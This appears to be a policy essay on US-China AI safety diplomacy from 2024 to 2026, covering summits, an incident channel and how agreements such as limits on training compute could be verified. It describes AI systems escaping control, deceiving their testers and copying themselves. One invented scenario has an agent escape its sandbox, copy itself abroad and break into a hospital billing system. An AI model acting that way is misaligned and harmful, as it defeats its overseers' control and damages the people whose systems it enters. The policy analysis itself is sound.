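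On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, but it was new for China. Two months earlier, China had not joined the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a broader blueprint on military AI in Seoul. The Lima statement is a single sentence with no means of checking compliance. It concerns armed forces, so it is not evidence of how Chinese AI companies behave.

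### Scientists who kept talking

Unofficial meetings went further than the official ones. Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed systems that might escape human control by deceiving the people who test them.

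Such meetings can settle the meaning of terms before governments negotiate over them, and TC260's later Frameworks cover several of the same dangers. But the scientists can't commit anyone. Even if Yao signs a red line on self-copying, a former student of his can still release a model without testing for it.

### A British dialogue, an action plan and a new organisation

China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI in 2025. Britain is a useful partner for China because it has one of the world's most experienced testing institutes and is not competing to lead in AI. British testers have since examined Chinese models such as Kimi K3, though they could have done so without the dialogue once they had access.

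On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points are about spreading AI, with sections on computing infrastructure, data, open source and help for poorer countries. The safety section calls for risk assessment, graded management, shared information about threats and a joint emergency response. These measures are sensible, but Li did not assign responsibility for them or set deadlines.

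Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It was founded in July 2026 with 29 members. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at the World AI Conference on 17 July. Those countries and China appear to be the founding members. The organisation may well help a ministry in Africa or Central Asia that has no AI specialists of its own. It can do little about frontier risk, because China is the only member known to have several frontier developers, and Beijing does not need an international body to regulate them.

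The two governments also disagree about where AI rules should come from. Xinhua reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September 2026 that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance and that China was willing to keep talking directly with the United States. The American administration rejects a central role for the UN. It has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That leaves direct talks between the two governments, whose leaders met three times in 2026.

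### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), scholars at Fudan University described AI as a major focus of the summit and asked whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

At the summit, the Chinese and U.S. leaders reached only a procedural agreement on AI, which was to hold a government dialogue. Guo announced it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, soybeans and rare earths but doesn't mention AI.

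Later events show that Washington had agreed to an AI dialogue, although its summary didn't mention one. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the two governments' summaries in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and finds that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. An AI dialogue fit the Chinese account better, which helps explain the omission. To learn what the two governments have agreed, readers can look for points that appear in both summaries.

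The US-China dialogue on AI took four months to begin. The two teams held it in September during a round of trade talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called it the countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

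### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington produced the most concrete result of the year. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' wording side by side and shows two differences. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The Americans also expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese expected it "in November".

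The difference over the name may matter because most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability. No such system exists yet, so a channel for "super intelligence incidents" could in theory cover nothing. The White House plainly uses the term for today's technology too, but an official could use the ambiguity as an excuse not to report an embarrassing accident.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for the channel. Before the summit, according to Stan, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, then wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

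The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts would make stability less dependent on the two leaders. His point also applies to the AI channel. Trump and Xi get on well, but lower-level officials would have to handle the first response if an AI agent escaped.

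Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for regular talks in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology in California. An official who has never spoken to a foreign counterpart has little reason to believe a strange warning from that person.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two leaders met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

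Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected strong regulation of AI in his own speech that day.

News outlets then reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump's interview with NBC, in which he said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. Xinhua's official summary of the meeting doesn't contain the phrase or anything similar. It presents coordination on AI as an appeal by Xi, not as an agreement, and the action plan that the two sides did agree on is for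 the relationship as a whole.

The next day, Bessent described a different result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that an officer switched the system on the day before. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

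| Summit | What China announced on AI | What American officials announced on AI | In both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue | Nothing in the White House's summary | Nothing |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with a round in November; an incident channel | The same, with a round by November | The dialogue and the channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call for coordination and human control | "Minimum guardrails" (Trump); humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | A general wish for human control |

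The guardrails are therefore best treated as a remark by Trump. He may have meant it, but neither country's regulators have an agreed text to apply.

### The missing November round

The dialogue's next round was due in November. According to Wallstreetcn, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 8 October when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to other departments. Later that month, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the results of the Shenzhen summit, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 17 November the dialogue still had no separate date.

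By early December neither government was known to have announced that the round had taken place. It may have happened quietly, or officials may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the round, since Bessent had linked that meeting to the dialogue. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered farm trade and Iran, so the two presidents could not have settled how to test a model. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two to meet again.

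A delay of some weeks means little in itself, but the two sides had a lot to settle in the November round. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two sides had left specific questions for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists some of them: which situations count as a major risk, which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how fast and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. As far as anyone outside the two governments knows, all of these questions are still open.

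### An invented incident

Suppose Lantern, an invented developer in Chengdu, is testing a new agent in January 2027. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent escapes its test environment and starts a copy of itself on rented servers in Singapore. The copy breaks into the billing system of a hospital group in Ohio, where it is 1 p.m. on Friday. Lantern's engineers notice at 11 and stop the agent in Chengdu, but they can't reach the copy.

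It is unclear whether anyone has to report the incident. Bessent speaks of "serious incidents". A break-in at a billing system might be an ordinary crime, and it might get a low grade under TC260's incident guide. Under the American proposal of September, it would need to threaten national security to count. Yet an AI system that copies itself abroad against its developer's wishes is close to what both governments mean by loss of control. Lantern could argue with equal confidence that the incident is trivial or that it is historic.

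Lantern would probably tell the CAC or the local police. Somebody in Beijing would then have to call somebody in Washington, where it is late on Friday night. Neither government has said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's Treasury Department negotiated the channel, but it can't disconnect a hospital's computers. If the warning passes through five offices and each takes an hour, the copy has five more hours to spread.

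Beijing would have to decide what to send the Americans. Lantern's logs would help them most, but would also reveal how capable the agent is and perhaps a software flaw that nobody else knows about, so Beijing might prefer to send two sentences. An American official who reads that a Chinese system entered a hospital network by accident would then have to decide whether to believe it, because a state hacker caught in the act would say the same. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fears that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack in this way.

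Nobody has said what each side must do next, including whether Lantern would have to shut down its other agents or whether Washington would have to keep the warning confidential. If a warning could put Lantern on an American blacklist, the company has a reason to wait and hope that nobody notices. The servers are also in Singapore, which isn't a party to the channel.

| Question | Publicly settled by December 2026 | A rule that would settle it |
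|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents, undefined | Any AI system that enters outsiders' computers without its developer's approval |
| Recipient | Nobody named | One duty office in each capital, open day and night |
| Evidence | Nothing | Times, server addresses and method of entry, but no model weights |
| Duty to act | A prompt warning, with no deadline | A first warning within two hours, and no penalty for having sent it |

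The rules in the last column are only suggestions, and the first may be so broad that it produces too many minor alerts. But none of them requires either side to reveal how it builds its models. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks cooperation could start with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

The incident in the example could as easily begin in San Francisco. The known break-ins of summer 2026 involved American models, and OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to want the channel to work.

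### Room for narrow cooperation

Supporters of talks mostly want limited cooperation. They think the two governments could warn each other of incidents, compare methods for testing models, and work against criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Graylin and colleagues heard more interest in misuse than in loss of control when they visited Shanghai. A terrorist with an engineered virus would threaten both countries, and neither benefits from being easier to attack.

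Some former American officials give a more self-interested reason for the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument is useful in Washington because it doesn't require any goodwill from China, but Chinese officials who hear that the Americans value the talks as a source of intelligence will tell their own experts to say less.

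### The fear that Beijing wants chips

Critics expect China to use the talks to get export controls loosened. Before the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American research institute, wrote that China would probably seek lower tariffs and looser sanctions and export controls. The Geneva talks and the way the new dialogue began both support this view. Bessent leads for the United States on both trade and AI, and the first AI discussion took place during trade talks, so either side can easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

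China has also broken off safety talks in protest before, suspending nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi was due to meet Trump. If Beijing saw the AI dialogue mainly as leverage over those restrictions, it should have responded in a similar way. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the truce. Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety.

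This is one case, and China had good reasons not to spoil a summit it was hosting, but it does suggest that Beijing wants more from the talks than chips. The critics' fear is a reason to keep chips off the agenda, which American negotiators can do by refusing to discuss them. It is a reason to avoid talks altogether only if those negotiators can't be trusted to refuse. That risk is real under a president who likes large deals, and a mistake would be serious, because the lead in computing power is what would let the United States slow down without falling behind.

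### Chinese doubts about American leadership

There is distrust on the Chinese side too. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would keep tightening its controls whatever happened. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service, 2026).

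Chinese experts also ask why Washington should lead on AI safety when it has no federal AI law. The question is fair, though China has no general AI law either. Negotiators from each country could truthfully cite rules that have no close equivalent in the other, such as China's filing procedure and the US state laws on catastrophic risk.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that he expects cooperation at the federal level to be slow and suggested that California go first, building trust and rules that others can adopt. The idea is more plausible because most leading American developers are based in California. However, a state can't run a crisis line with Beijing, and the US Constitution leaves treaties to the federal government.

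### What each agreement would have to verify

Only some of the proposed agreements with China would depend on the word of Chinese developers. People who call an agreement pointless often assume that any agreement would.

| Agreement | What verification would take | Does it rest on trusting Chinese developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | None, since each side runs its own tests | No |
| Joint work against criminals and terrorists | Shared police evidence; trial orders to check that laboratories screen their customers | Hardly |
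| Incident warnings | Victims' own records, after the event | Partly, because an incident that harms nobody abroad can stay secret |
| Tests before every release | Access to the model, or trusted inspectors | Yes for closed models; much less for open ones |
| Human control of weapons | Inspection of military systems, which neither side is likely to allow | No, it rests on trusting armed forces |
| Limits on training | A count of chips and inspection of data centres | Only as far as the inspections fail |

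Shared test methods, apart from those for weapons, are the safest place to begin. An American laboratory that learns from a Chinese one a better way to detect deception benefits even if the Chinese laboratory never uses the method.

Incident warnings also depend on companies, because the Chinese government can pass on only what its companies report, and a company may prefer not to report an incident. A channel that carried only half of the serious incidents would still be better than none, as long as nobody treated the absence of a warning as proof that no serious incident had occurred.

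#### Tests before release

China's open releases make a promise to test every frontier model easier to verify than it would normally be. American testers can download a Chinese model and repeat the tests, so they would soon find out if a developer had lied about the results. This check would come too late to prevent the release unless the agreement gave outsiders the model some weeks earlier, which is more time than UK AISI and CAISI had with Kimi K3.

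Beijing would have the harder task because the leading American models are closed. Chinese testers can examine them only through the companies' services, where filters hide part of what the models can do, and American companies restrict or refuse many Chinese users. Under such an agreement, China would have to trust OpenAI and Anthropic more than the United States would have to trust DeepSeek. The two sides would be in the same position for Chinese models that stay closed.

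#### Limits on training

An agreement to limit the training of very large models needs by far the most verification, because a side that cheats could gain a decisive lead. The usual proposal is to measure computing power, since a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the figure in China's draft export controls. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a run at the limit would take about 32,000 chips for three months. Including cooling, those chips might use 50 megawatts, enough for power companies to notice and for the site to be visible in satellite images.

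Inspectors could visit the declared sites and check a sample of the work, so verification would depend very little on the developer's honesty. If 5 percent of the developer's records were false, and inspectors checked 60 randomly chosen records against what the machines had done, they would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false record.

The method fails for undeclared sites. A developer could split the run across ten ordinary data centres with 3,200 chips each, although connecting them would slow the work. Training methods also improve. If a model of the same ability needed a third as many operations each year as the year before, about 3,600 chips would be enough after two years, and the limit would have to fall to keep up. A limit on training also doesn't stop a developer from using an existing model in-house to design the next one.

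Verification of this kind therefore needs a record of who owns the chips, starting at the factory. The United States has an advantage because its companies design most of the best chips. That advantage will shrink as Huawei makes more of China's chips, so inspections will probably be harder to arrange in five years than they are now.

Neither government has come close to offering the inspections that a limit on training would require. Chinese officials speak of human control but have not invited foreign inspectors into a data centre. The United States would have to let Chinese or international inspectors into its most valuable companies, and Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control". At the end of 2026, the White House's refusal would have blocked a limit on training even if every Chinese developer had been extremely cautious.
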